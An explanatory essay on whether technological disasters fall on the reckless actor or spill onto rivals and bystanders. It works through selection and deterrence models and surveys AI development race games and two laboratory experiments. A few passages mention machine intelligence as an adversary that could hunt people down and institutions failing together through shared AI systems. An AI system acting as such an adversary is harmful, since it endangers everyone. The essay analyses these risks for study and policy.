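# Whether technological catastrophes harm only the reckless actor or everyone

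## What it means for a catastrophe to fall on the reckless actor alone

Some technological catastrophes ruin the firm, laboratory or state whose choices caused them and leave almost everyone else unaffected. Others do most of their damage to competitors, neighbours or strangers on another continent. The difference matters to economists, evolutionary theorists and people who study global risks because a careless actor that keeps ruining only itself will eventually learn caution or disappear, while one whose disasters harm other people instead may do neither.

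Suppose a trading firm puts an untested program in charge of its own money, and the program misfires and empties the firm's accounts by evening. The owners lose everything and some staff need new jobs, but the firm's competitors open the next morning as usual. Now suppose a laboratory handles a dangerous virus carelessly, a technician goes home infected, and the virus spreads around the world within months. The laboratory may lose people, money and its licence, but its losses are a tiny share of the total damage.

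A catastrophe falls on the reckless actor alone if nobody else bears the damage. How far the damage travels matters only so far as it affects who bears it, and calling a disaster "local" confuses the two. A chemical leak may travel no further than the town beside the plant and still fall almost entirely on families who never worked there. A software fault may stop a retailer's own warehouses on five continents at once but harm hardly anyone except the retailer.

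### Own loss, spillover and the people harmed

The actor is the firm, laboratory or state whose choices create the risk. Own loss is the part of a disaster's damage that this actor bears, and spillover is the part that falls on anyone else. Some spillover hits rivals, who compete with the actor for the same market, prize or power. The rest hits bystanders, such as neighbours or the general public, who don't compete with the actor. Customers are also bystanders, but unlike people who never used the product, they can take their money elsewhere if they get hurt, which turns some of their loss into the actor's own.

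The risk of a disaster deters an actor to the extent that the actor expects to bear the loss. If a disaster would cost a firm ten million dollars and the public ten billion, a firm that considers only its own losses will spend on prevention as though ten million were at stake. Bankruptcy can reduce the firm's expected loss further. An article in Lawfare argues that an AI developer's liability effectively stops at what it can pay, and the victims absorb the rest.

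Selection for prudence is a different process, in which cautious actors gain share because reckless ones fail or shrink. It depends on how much the reckless actor loses compared with its rivals. A firm can lose heavily and still gain on its rivals if they lose more. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed this for ordinary competition. The economist Milton Friedman had conjectured that profit maximisation sums up what a firm needs to survive. Schaffer's counterexample is a firm with market power that gives up some profit in a way that costs its profit-maximising competitors even more. Its own chance of survival falls, but theirs falls further, so it is more likely to outlast them. Schaffer calls such behaviour "spiteful", but an accident that badly damages the firm responsible and destroys its competitors has the same effect.

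The cost to society is simply the sum: the actor's loss, plus the rivals', plus the bystanders'.

Deterrence works only if the actor foresees the loss. Selection can work without foresight, because ruin removes actors who didn't know the risk as well as those who knowingly took it, but it requires that actors face such risks repeatedly and that some survive.

### A worked example

The following illustration uses invented numbers. In each period, a large number of firms are newly paired, one reckless and one cautious. In a quiet period, the reckless firm, which saves money on safety, grows by a factor g, while the cautious firm stays the same size. With probability p, a disaster strikes instead and destroys the reckless firm and a fraction s of its cautious partner.

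On average, then, a reckless firm ends the period at (1 − p)g times its starting size. A cautious firm keeps its full size with probability 1 − p and the fraction 1 − s with probability p, which averages out at 1 − ps. Caution gains ground when

1 − ps > (1 − p)g,

and rearranging gives

p > (g − 1)/(g − s).

Suppose a reckless firm grows by 50% in each period without a disaster (g = 1.5). If disasters harm only that firm (s = 0), caution gains ground once the chance of disaster exceeds 33% per period. If each disaster also destroys half of the firm's partner (s = 0.5), the chance has to exceed 50%. If it destroys the whole partner (s = 1), the threshold is 100%. Caution then never gains ground, however dangerous the technology is, because the reckless firm benefits from the quiet periods and disasters destroy both firms.

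The threshold can also fall. A cautious firm that takes on its ruined partner's customers has, in effect, a negative s. If it grows by half this way, the disaster risk needs to be only 25% for caution to be the better choice.

The formula does not include bystanders' losses. The threshold is the same whether a disaster hurts nobody outside the industry or kills a million people, as long as the rival firm suffers equally in both cases. Harm to the public affects the contest only if the public can penalize firms for it, for instance through courts, boycotts or regulators.

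In the same set-up, a firm that cares only about its own expected size does better with caution once (1 − p)g drops below 1, which happens when p passes 33%, whatever the value of s. To find society's threshold, suppose a disaster does bystanders harm equal to b times the reckless firm's starting size. The expected net gain from recklessness is then (g − 1) − p(g + s + b), so caution is better overall whenever p exceeds (g − 1)/(g + s + b).

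| Fraction of the partner destroyed (s) | Caution is in the actor's own interest above | Caution gains ground above | Caution is better overall above, if bystanders lose nothing (b = 0) | Caution is better overall above, if bystanders lose ten times the firm's size (b = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 4.3% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 50% | 25% | 4.2% |
| 1 | 33% | never | 20% | 4.0% |

All three standards agree only when the actor bears the whole loss. Some published race models start from that case, including the one in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), whose baseline confines the setback to the unsafe player. If bystanders are harmed too, a 10% risk is far too high for society but still an excellent bet for the firm. If the rival is also damaged, a self-interested firm that understood the odds would still refuse a 40% risk, but competition no longer weeds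 out firms that take it anyway.

### Few rivals or many, separate disasters or one

Two assumptions in this example carry a lot of weight.

The first assumption is that every reckless firm is paired with a cautious one, so its disaster hits a cautious firm and no reckless firm suffers from another's mistake. This is reasonable for a two-firm race but poorly describes a crowded industry, where a reckless firm's neighbours may be reckless too. If the pairs form at random and a share x of all firms is reckless, every firm faces the same chance of being paired with a firm that has a disaster. Both averages then shrink by the same factor, 1 − xps, so s drops out of the comparison and the threshold returns to 33%, however much damage rivals suffer.

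Biologists have reached a similar result about animals that harm their competitors. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, distinguish the actor, the individuals it harms, and the unharmed individuals that benefit from reduced competition. In a well-mixed population of N competitors, natural selection favours indiscriminate harm only if the actor directly loses less fitness than 1/N of the total gain from reduced competition, because the actor receives 1/N of that gain. This share falls from a half with two competitors to a thousandth with a thousand. They conclude that harming others is most advantageous in small populations or where competition is local, which fits Schaffer's condition that firms must have market power. Spillover onto rivals therefore does most to protect recklessness when there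 are few rivals.

A shared hazard is a risk of disaster that strikes all competitors at once, whoever caused it. Having many competitors doesn't help, though, if the disaster is severe enough to destroy them all, because no cautious or reckless actors would be left to compare.

The other assumption is that disasters strike the pairs independently. If they do, and there are many pairs, luck evens out and simple averages give the right answer. Simple averages are wrong when one event hits many actors of the same type together, because growth compounds, and a group that loses 90% of its size must grow tenfold to recover. *Scales of risk and adaptive 'dread'* (McNamara, Dall and Houston, 2025) derives the correction for inherited attitudes to risk. It compares deaths that strike carriers of a gene one at a time with catastrophes that kill a fixed share k of all carriers at once. For the same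 average death rate, the catastrophes reduce the gene's long-run growth by −log(1 − k)/k times as much, which is about 1.5 times when a catastrophe kills 60% of the carriers.

The same correction changes the numbers for firms. Suppose every reckless firm relies on the same shortcut, so that a disaster shrinks them all by 90% in the same period. If cautious firms escape, the threshold is 36% with simple averaging but 15% with compounding. If the disaster also shrinks every cautious firm by half, the compounded threshold is 20%. If it shrinks them by 90% too, cautious firms again never gain ground. A weakness common to reckless firms therefore makes selection harsher only if cautious firms don't share it.

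### Local to whom?

A collapse that stops at a country's border may still destroy every firm inside it. If the government's recklessness caused the collapse, the reckless actor is the state, and a more careful neighboring state survives, so caution can become more common among states. Within the country, careful and careless firms fail together, so their proportions do not change. For the same event, s is therefore close to 0 in competition among states and close to 1 in competition among the country's firms.

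McNamara and colleagues encounter this problem with groups of early humans. If few individuals moved between groups, nearly all carriers of a new gene lived in one group, and a disaster there was a catastrophe for the gene. If individuals moved freely, the carriers were scattered across groups, and the same disaster hit only some of them. But scattering does not spread the risk if all the groups live under the same weather.

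On the best-known scale of disaster size, a disaster can be local and still destroy the people it hits. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global), intensity (endurable or terminal) and probability. His example of a local terminal risk is genocide, which destroys the people it targets while humanity as a whole survives. Bostrom also notes that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would not permanently destroy humanity's potential but might be terminal for the cities most likely to be hit.

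A later version, in Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), has five grades of scope: personal, local, global, trans-generational (affecting numerous generations) and pan-generational (affecting all or almost all future generations). Severity runs from imperceptible through endurable to crushing. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a recession in one country is local and endurable, and genocide is local and crushing. Existential risks, which threaten humanity's entire future, are pan-generational and crushing.

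In this version "local" can mean either a geographical region or a distinct group, whose members may live anywhere. Neither axis shows who caused the harm, so a state that ruins itself and a state that ruins its neighbour can fall in the same cell. This doesn't matter for Bostrom's purpose, which is to decide which risks deserve most attention, but it means that a disaster's place on the scale doesn't show whether carelessness will correct itself. Similarly, *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) describes the Fukushima nuclear accident as "of local scope", which is true on a planetary scale but doesn't show how the loss was divided between the plant's operator and everybody else.

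### Five ways damage spreads

Avin and colleagues break a global catastrophe into three parts: a critical system fails, some mechanism spreads the failure around the world, and people fail to prevent or limit the disaster. A critical system is one that people need to survive in their present numbers and way of life. A large asteroid would qualify as a global catastrophe if nobody had the means to deflect it, its dust spread through the atmosphere, and the loss of sunlight wrecked the food supply. They distinguish three ways the failure can spread: events that are naturally global in scale, replicators (things that copy themselves), and networks that people have built. Dividing these further, into five routes, helps show how much of the damage stays with the actor.

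The oldest way for harm to spread is physical dispersal, in which damage weakens with distance. Radiation from a small source falls to a quarter of its strength when the distance doubles, and a poison thins out as it mixes with air or water. The actor usually stands closest and suffers some of the worst harm, as do the neighbours, but rivals in other cities are mostly safe. Selection against reckless actors can therefore work well here, despite the harm to neighbours. A large enough release can overcome dilution, though. Avin and colleagues point out that dust and toxins can spread globally through air and water without replicating.

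Distance does not protect people from something harmful that copies itself. Thirty doublings turn one copy of a virus or a computer worm into about a billion, and the last copy can be as harmful as the first. The actor can lose only so much, but the number of copies has no such limit, so the actor's loss becomes a smaller share of the total with each doubling. Human networks speed up the spread, as when air travel carries a bacterium or the internet carries a worm. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) observe that an early response to exponential spread may achieve much more than a late one, and that a pathogen with a long incubation period can travel far before anyone notices it.

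Damage can also build up in a resource that many people share. If a thousand people use a lake equally, a user who does a thousand dollars' worth of damage to it bears only one dollar of that damage, which is a weak deterrent. There may be no selection against careless users at all, because they drink the same water as careful users and keep the money they saved on waste treatment.

A failure can also harm many people without anything spreading, because they all depend on what failed. When a payment system stops, nobody connected to it can use it to pay or be paid. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that if essential institutions rely on the same AI models, infrastructure or decision pipelines, they may fail together instead of one by one. The supplier of the failed system loses its fees and perhaps its reputation, and its customers may lose far more.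 Competitors that rely on the same component fail too, which leaves any competitor that built its own in a very good position.

Deliberate action by an adversary is the hardest of these to predict from physical facts. A thief chooses where to use a stolen weapon or pathogen, so the careless actor who lost it might be the first target or might escape entirely. An adversary who wants to reach everyone can also anticipate shelters and survival plans and try to get around them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this agency risk, and they include nonhuman adversaries such as machine intelligence.

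Real disasters often combine these routes. A pandemic pathogen copies itself, spreads through the air, and travels on a transport network that millions of people need for other reasons.

### How a disaster starts, grows and reaches everyone

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify extinction risks by the points at which people might stop them. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. The probability of extinction is the product of three probabilities: that prevention fails, that response fails if prevention has failed, and that resilience fails if both have failed. Halving any one of these therefore halves the probability of extinction.

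Their account of prevention starts from the observation, close to the logic of own loss, that people tend to avoid and discourage processes that harm them. A process can therefore do great harm only if it needs very little help from people or if people somehow fail to avoid or discourage it. Apart from natural events, how that failure happens depends on how many people it takes to cause the harm and what those people know.

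When a small group triggers a disaster, it is an unseen risk if nobody had foreseen it, an accident risk if the group knew of the danger but didn't intend the harm, and a malicious risk if the group wanted the harm. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues put the boundary between small and large groups somewhere between a hundred thousand and a million people. When a large group causes harm, it is a latent risk if the group doesn't know about the harm, a commons risk if it knows and carries on regardless, and a conflict risk if people set out to hurt one another. The widespread use of asbestos before anyone had recognised the health damage was a latent risk.

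Fear of loss can restrain an actor most in the accident class, where the actor knows the danger and would rather avoid it. It can't restrain an actor who doesn't see the risk, although that actor's ruin could still prevent it from taking further risks. A malicious group may accept its own destruction to achieve its aims. In a commons risk, each participant knows about the damage but bears too little of it to stop.

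Growth also takes three forms. A large risk is already global before anyone can respond, as with a big asteroid. A leverage risk becomes global in a few steps, often through systems designed to concentrate power or control, such as a nuclear chain of command. A cascading risk grows through many moderate steps, which leaves more time to intervene. When a disaster begins in one firm or laboratory, the growth stage largely determines how much of the damage spills over to others.

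To kill everyone directly, a catastrophe must be everywhere people could be (ubiquity), travel with them (vector), or involve someone who hunts them down (agency). It could also wipe out humanity slowly, by ruining the environment people need (habitat) or by removing an ability societies can't survive without (capability).

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify two imagined nuclear wars differently. In the first, a faulty warning system leads a state to launch by mistake, and the smoke causes a nuclear winter that nobody survives. They class this as an accident that grows by leverage and ends through habitat. In the second, a conventional war escalates into a nuclear one, and some people survive, but civilisation never recovers enough to withstand a later shock. They class this as a conflict that also grows by leverage but ends through capability.

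A mistaken nuclear launch is hard to classify as a disaster that harms either the actor or other people, because the nuclear winter that follows destroys the launching state along with everyone else. That state loses everything, so it has as strong a reason to be careful as any actor could have. But its rivals are destroyed too, so the disaster does not leave behind a more cautious set of states.

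## Models and experiments on private and shared disaster

An actor may still risk a disaster that would ruin both itself and its rivals if holding back seems worse. Game theorists have built several models of this situation, mostly with AI developers in mind, and disagree about whether a shared risk makes competitors more or less careful. The actors here are competing firms or laboratories, though some of the models may also apply to states.

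### When disaster ruins every competitor

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended; otherwise, there is a disaster.

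A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A disaster leaves every team with nothing, whichever team caused it. The disaster need not be extinction. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) point out in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that a disaster that led to a complete ban on the technology would have the same effect on the firms.

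If the teams know one another's capabilities and the strongest leads the next by Δ, the second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader's level is q, overtaking gives the second team about q − Δ, while staying behind gives it (1 − e)q. Staying behind is at least as good when q is no higher than Δ/e, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake. At that level, with a lead of 0.2, the risk of disaster is 80% if e = 1 and 60% if e = 0.5.

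Adding teams and giving them more information both tend to raise the chance of disaster. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, the average chance of disaster is 50% if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and 67% if every team knows every team's capability. With five teams, the figures are 80% and 83%.

In this model a shared disaster restrains the teams, because a winner that neglects safety is likely to destroy its own prize. But it also means that a trailing team can't gain by waiting for the leader to fail. Suppose instead, in a variation that is not in the original paper, that a disaster ruins only the winner, and each loser keeps a payoff of d because it can carry on with its own project. Staying behind now gives the second team (1 − e)q + d(1 − q). The highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake it rises from Δ/e to (Δ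 + d)/(e + d). With e = 1, a lead of 0.2 and d = 0.5, the risk of disaster drops from 80% to 53%.

Making defeat less bad for the losing firms has a similar effect. Bova and colleagues add a windfall clause to the model, under which the winner donates part of any enormous profits to good causes. If the firms pledge half the prize and value the donations as highly as keeping the money, the effective enmity halves, and a leader can raise its safety level from 0.2 to 0.4. Bova and colleagues also find that firms have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous.

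### A race game with adjustable spillover

Han and colleagues extend their race game so that the damage to a safe rival can take any value from nothing to everything.

Two players race through W rounds of development. In each round, a player either follows safety precautions at a cost c or ignores them, which costs nothing and makes it s times as fast. The players split a market benefit b in every round in proportion to their speeds, and the first to finish takes a prize B, which they share if they tie. A player that ignores safety throughout loses everything with probability p_r. The same disaster destroys a fraction γ of a safe rival's payoff, so the disaster is purely private when γ = 0 and fully shared when γ = 1. In the full game, a player that ignores safety may also be caught and lose that round's benefit.

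Players follow one of three strategies. Some always play safe, some never do, and "conditionally safe" players start safe and then copy what their rival did in the previous round. Players tend to imitate others who earn more rather than work out an optimal plan, and occasionally one tries a different strategy. Below, one strategy "prevails" over another if a single newcomer using it is more likely to take over a population of the other type than the reverse. In a large population, the strategy that prevails is the one that earns more against an even mix of both.

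The later paper *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) studies how population structure changes the outcome. It uses the private version, in which risk-takers lose all their benefits in a disaster.

### Short races, where the prize is nearly everything

A race is short here if the final prize far outweighs what the players earn along the way. If we ignore those smaller earnings and measure payoffs in units of B/W per round, two safe players earn 1/2 each. Two unsafe players finish sooner but may lose everything, so they earn (1 − p_r)s/2 each. An unsafe player facing a safe one earns (1 − p_r)s, and the safe player earns almost nothing.

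Two safe players therefore do better than two unsafe ones if 1/2 > (1 − p_r)s/2, or

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

But safe play prevails over unsafe play only if 1/2 + 0 > (1 − p_r)(s + s/2), or

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

If cutting corners makes a player 50% faster (s = 1.5), these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, everyone would earn more if everyone played safe, but imitation leads the population to cut corners. Adding teams widens this range because a single unsafe team is enough to beat all the safe ones. With five teams, the lower threshold stays at 33% and the upper one rises to 94%.

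Changing γ hardly moves either threshold, because γ can reduce only what a safe player earns against an unsafe one, and the safe player has already lost the prize in that case. In the earlier two-firm example, by contrast, the cautious firm kept its full size in periods without a disaster, so it had much more to lose from its partner's disaster.

This result depends on an assumption that is easy to miss. When a disaster ruins the unsafe player, the payoffs in the game don't pass the prize on to the safe one. For many races that seems wrong: if the leading laboratory burns down, the runner-up can usually still finish. Suppose instead that the surviving safe player finishes and collects a fraction 1 − γ of the prize. (This variation is not in Han and colleagues' paper.) The threshold for safe play to prevail becomes

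p_r > (3s − 1)/(3s + 2(1 − γ)).

At s = 1.5 this is 54% for a private disaster and 78% for a fully shared one. In a short race, spillover is unimportant only if the prize disappears along with the firm about to win it.

### Long races, where income along the way matters more

If the finish is very far off, the prize hardly matters and the players compete for the benefits in each round. With b = 4, c = 1 and no detection, two safe players earn 4/2 − 1 = 1 each per round. Two unsafe players earn 2 each, and each keeps this with probability 1 − p_r. A conditionally safe player that meets an unsafe one copies it from the second round on, so it also earns about 2 per round, multiplied by 1 − γp_r to account for damage from its rival's disasters.

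Conditionally safe play prevails over unsafe play if

1 + 2(1 − γp_r) > 2(1 − p_r) + 2(1 − p_r),

which simplifies to

p_r > 1/(4 − 2γ).

Caution becomes the better choice when the risk of disaster exceeds 25% if the disaster is private, 33% if the rival loses half, and 50% if the rival loses everything. A fully shared disaster therefore doubles the threshold.

Part of this doubling looks like an artefact. The conditionally safe player makes unsafe moves in nearly every round against an unsafe rival, yet the payoffs give it no disaster risk. This seems to conflict with the game's general rule that a player's risk rises with its share of unsafe moves. If it ran the same risk as its rival, the threshold would already be 50% at γ = 0. Players who always play safe avoid this problem, and for them the effect goes the same way but is much smaller. With s = 1.5, the threshold at which they prevail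 rises from 64% to 74% as γ goes from 0 to 1.

The following table collects the thresholds for s = 1.5, b = 4, c = 1 and no detection.

| Race and type of safe player | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short race, always or conditionally safe | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| Short race, always safe, if the survivor can collect what is left of the prize | 54% | 64% | 78% |
| Long race, always safe | 64% | 68% | 74% |
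| Long race, conditionally safe | 25% | 33% | 50% |

Han and colleagues argue that in the long race, sharing the disaster raises social welfare because it removes excess caution. Whatever the value of γ, two safe players earn more than two unsafe ones only if the risk exceeds 50%. Yet when disasters are private, conditionally safe players can prevail at a risk of 30% or 40%, even though all the developers would have earned more by hurrying. Welfare in this calculation is the average payoff of the players, so it leaves out harm to anyone else, such as people who live near the laboratory.

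### A shared loss that drops out of the decision

Imitators respond to what has already happened to others. The next models assume players who look ahead and know the odds, and the prospect of a shared catastrophe is most likely to deter players of this kind.

According to Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, even that may not help. Two players can each deploy an AI system worth V at a cost I. With probability π the system is safe, and whoever deployed it gets the whole value. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each player D. In the winner-takes-all case, the player that deploys first expects

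πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the player that holds back expects

−(1 − π)D.

Both expressions contain the same catastrophe term, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Going first is therefore better whenever V exceeds I/π, however bad the catastrophe would be.

As an invented example, let I be 10, π be 80% and D be 200. Each player would rather deploy the system than let the other do so if it is worth more than 12.5. But the deployer expects a net gain only if the system is worth more than 62.5, and the two players expect a joint gain only if it is worth more than 112.5. At a value of 50, a player deploys despite an expected loss of 10, because holding back while the other deploys would mean an expected loss of 40.

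If the catastrophe is ten times worse, players still rush to deploy at 12.5, but the deployer's own break-even point rises to 512.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", which grows with the size of the catastrophe.

If each player thinks it is the more careful one, a worse catastrophe intensifies the race. Suppose a player believes its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. By deploying first, it expects to avoid a tenth of D, which is 20 in the original example. That is more than the cost of deploying, so it would deploy even a worthless system.

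The result depends on what happens to a player that waits. Tan compares the race with a nuclear standoff, where a state that does not strike keeps the peace and loses nothing, so the catastrophe counts only against striking. With the same numbers, a first strike becomes attractive only at 62.5, and that threshold rises with D. In the AI race, Tan assumes that waiting has no effect on the likelihood of catastrophe, because the rival will deploy at the same risk, so the catastrophe terms cancel. A penalty that falls only on the deployer would also stop them from cancelling, which is the basis of Tan's case for liability.

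### A shared hazard that can stop the race

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite result. In their model, the two firms also both lose everything in a catastrophe, but a large enough hazard makes unrestrained racing untenable.

Each firm continually chooses how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm's capability stays at or below the level that safety knowledge supports. Above that level, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any moment, and its likelihood rises or stays the same as the gap widens. The other firm's capability does not affect the risk. A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β.

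The results turn on the "effective hazard", which is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the safety threshold exactly as valuable as it is under the actual, possibly rising, hazard. There are two cutoffs:

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, racing forever is an equilibrium, and two firms at the safety threshold can't sustain a slow pace permanently. From 0.5 to 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above 1, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing in all circumstances is not.

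A firm that races instead of keeping to the safe pace gains 1 − g in capability per unit of time. If both firms race, each gains (1 − g)(α − β) in profit growth, so at a lower hazard they are better off racing. A leader that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival keeps racing. When the hazard is above the higher cutoff, even a short period without danger is worth that loss.

In the intermediate case, a firm's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Fudenberg and Koh consider a firm with a small lead at an effective hazard of 0.9. The leader could slow to the safe pace until its rival catches up, which is worthwhile if the rival will then slow down too. But if the rival will keep racing regardless, slowing down earns the leader 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit flow, compared with 0.3448 from racing immediately. The leader therefore races, even though both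 firms would prefer the safe pace.

When two firms are exactly level, neither can reduce the danger just by slowing down, because the other's capability keeps the frontier where it was. But a firm that drops back makes its rival the sole leader, and a sole leader has its own reason to avoid disaster. Fudenberg and Koh apply this argument repeatedly to put an upper bound on the probability of disaster in any equilibrium where the firms' future responses are credible.

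That protection weakens if models stay secret for a while before release. Joint racing is then a Nash equilibrium at any level of hazard, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its plan alone. This is a weaker test, since it doesn't require the firms' responses to unexpected moves to be credible. Pacing also becomes harder to sustain at intermediate hazards, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before anyone notices. If the hazard is high enough, though, pacing remains possible however long models stay secret.

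In an earlier model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), stopping is permanent, and the danger comes from developing the technology further, not from existing systems. When the risk is high, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival does. If the firms see each other's decisions immediately, they stop in time. If news of a stop travels too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. If the firms have too little confidence that their rival is rational, this happens in every equilibrium.

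### Whether one firm's restraint lowers the common risk

Tan's algebra and Fudenberg and Koh's can both be right, because they describe different choices. Tan's player chooses between deploying a dangerous system and letting its rival deploy an equally dangerous one, so it is choosing who takes the risk. Fudenberg and Koh's leader can reduce the risk by slowing down, because that slows the frontier, at least until the follower catches up.

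Other assumptions have the same effect. Tan's loser gets nothing, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's follower keeps earning and can recover. Tan's players make a single, irreversible decision at the end of the race, while the firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* can speed up or slow down as they watch each other. Tan also discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the loss from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their model covers the period before a race begins, when the players can still cooperate.

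The cancellation result is most convincing for a firm that is level with a rival it can't influence, and least convincing for one with a clear and visible lead. Shared catastrophes can still deter. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, for example, the winner bears the consequences of its own safety level, so every team weighs the danger to some extent.

In all of these models of shared ruin, any restraint comes from deterrence, since no careful firm survives a disaster to gain ground.

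### How much of the hurry comes from sharing the risk

A laboratory whose catastrophe would also ruin its rivals has two reasons to go faster than the group as a whole would like. It ignores the danger it creates for the others, and it wants to beat them. Gan (2026) tries to measure each of these in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

Gan models three laboratories during a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to use for research that strengthens its models. A catastrophe at any one laboratory destroys the stakes of all three. When the laboratories race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. When they follow a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, the period lasts 69 months and the chance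 is 4.1%.

At the racing speed, one more month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard by 8.3 percentage points. Cumulative hazard is the danger added up over time, so the probability of catastrophe would not fall by the same amount. A laboratory would refuse to wait only if it stood to lose a great deal by waiting. Impatience and disregard for the danger to others together account for only 0.75 of the 8.3 points, and Gan attributes the rest to competition for the prize.

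The contest's share of the extra risk depends on which cause is removed first. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, removing the contest first closes over 90% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule. If each laboratory first starts counting the full danger to everyone, the prize also becomes a weaker incentive, so removing the contest afterwards closes less of the gap. The contest's share averages 65% over the two orders. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, its share is 69% when removed first and 44% on average.

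These percentages are only as reliable as the scenario behind them. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan assumes that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on research. Gan then sets the strength of the contest at whatever level makes that choice rational, so it includes the effect of anything else that might make real laboratories hurry, such as overconfidence. The finding that the contest matters a lot therefore follows partly from how the model was set up.

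Still, the decomposition shows that confining a catastrophe to the laboratory that caused it would spare the others but would not directly give the reckless one a new reason to slow down. Each laboratory in the model already counts the threat to its own stake, and the prize would be as tempting as before. Gan also finds that one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partway. This puts the model somewhere between Tan's, where restraint changes nothing, and the cases in which Fudenberg and Koh's leader can make everyone safer.

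### An experiment with purely private risk

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), people recruited online played a version of the race game for money. Each participant ran a company competing against one other. In every round, both chose safe or unsafe development at the same time, knowing the other's earlier choices. A safe choice moved a company forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved it one and a half.

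The payoffs in each round match the long-race example above. Two safe players earned 1 each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player earned 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of ending it. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

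Unsafe play carried a purely private risk, so γ was zero throughout. A player who won or tied for first could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the task. The probability of a setback was the player's share of unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In a game of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always play safe earn 59 each. Two who always play unsafe earn an average of 61 each if the maximum is 10%, 27 if it is 60%, and 7 if it is 90%.

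Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered the prediction that people would play safe more often at 90% than at 60%, but the difference was close to zero (a standardised effect of −0.03). People's general appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, also didn't predict how often they played unsafe.

The 10% group was added later. Its players behaved somewhat differently from those in the other two groups, with standardised differences of about 0.3, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. According to a figure caption, there was more unsafe play at the two higher risks, while the regression estimates point towards less and aren't statistically significant. It would be unwise to draw conclusions from this comparison.

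The main positive results come from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 choices by 338 people. The rival's previous move was the strongest predictor of an unsafe choice. In a model without interactions, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival's previous move was unsafe. People who started with unsafe choices were also more likely to keep making them.

The evidence on race position, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of playing unsafe, but this was statistically significant (p = 0.048) only when the analysis included the player's first-round choice. When the player had just been unsafe and the rival safe, the estimates link a larger lead to higher odds of unsafe play. The rules also give players who are behind a reason to take risks that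 has little to do with fear. Only winners and tied players can suffer a setback, so someone who expects to lose can play unsafe for the higher payoff without expecting a setback.

The experiment counts against the idea that making reckless actors bear their own losses is enough to make them careful. Raising the maximum private risk from 60% to 90% made cutting corners far more costly, but people kept doing it. Professional managers with months to think might behave differently. The game was also too short for selection to work, because a ruined player lost one payment and was not replaced by a more cautious one.

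### An experiment with a shared loss

In an older experiment, groups faced a loss that they could avoid only by acting together. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski and colleagues (2008) put students into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group's total reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, the members had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing their remaining money, depending on the treatment.

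Paying a fair share meant giving up €20 and keeping €20. Someone who paid nothing in a failing group could expect to keep €4 when the risk of losing the money was 90%, €20 when it was 50% and €36 when it was 10%. Of the ten groups that played at each risk level, five reached the target at 90%, one at 50% and none at 10%.

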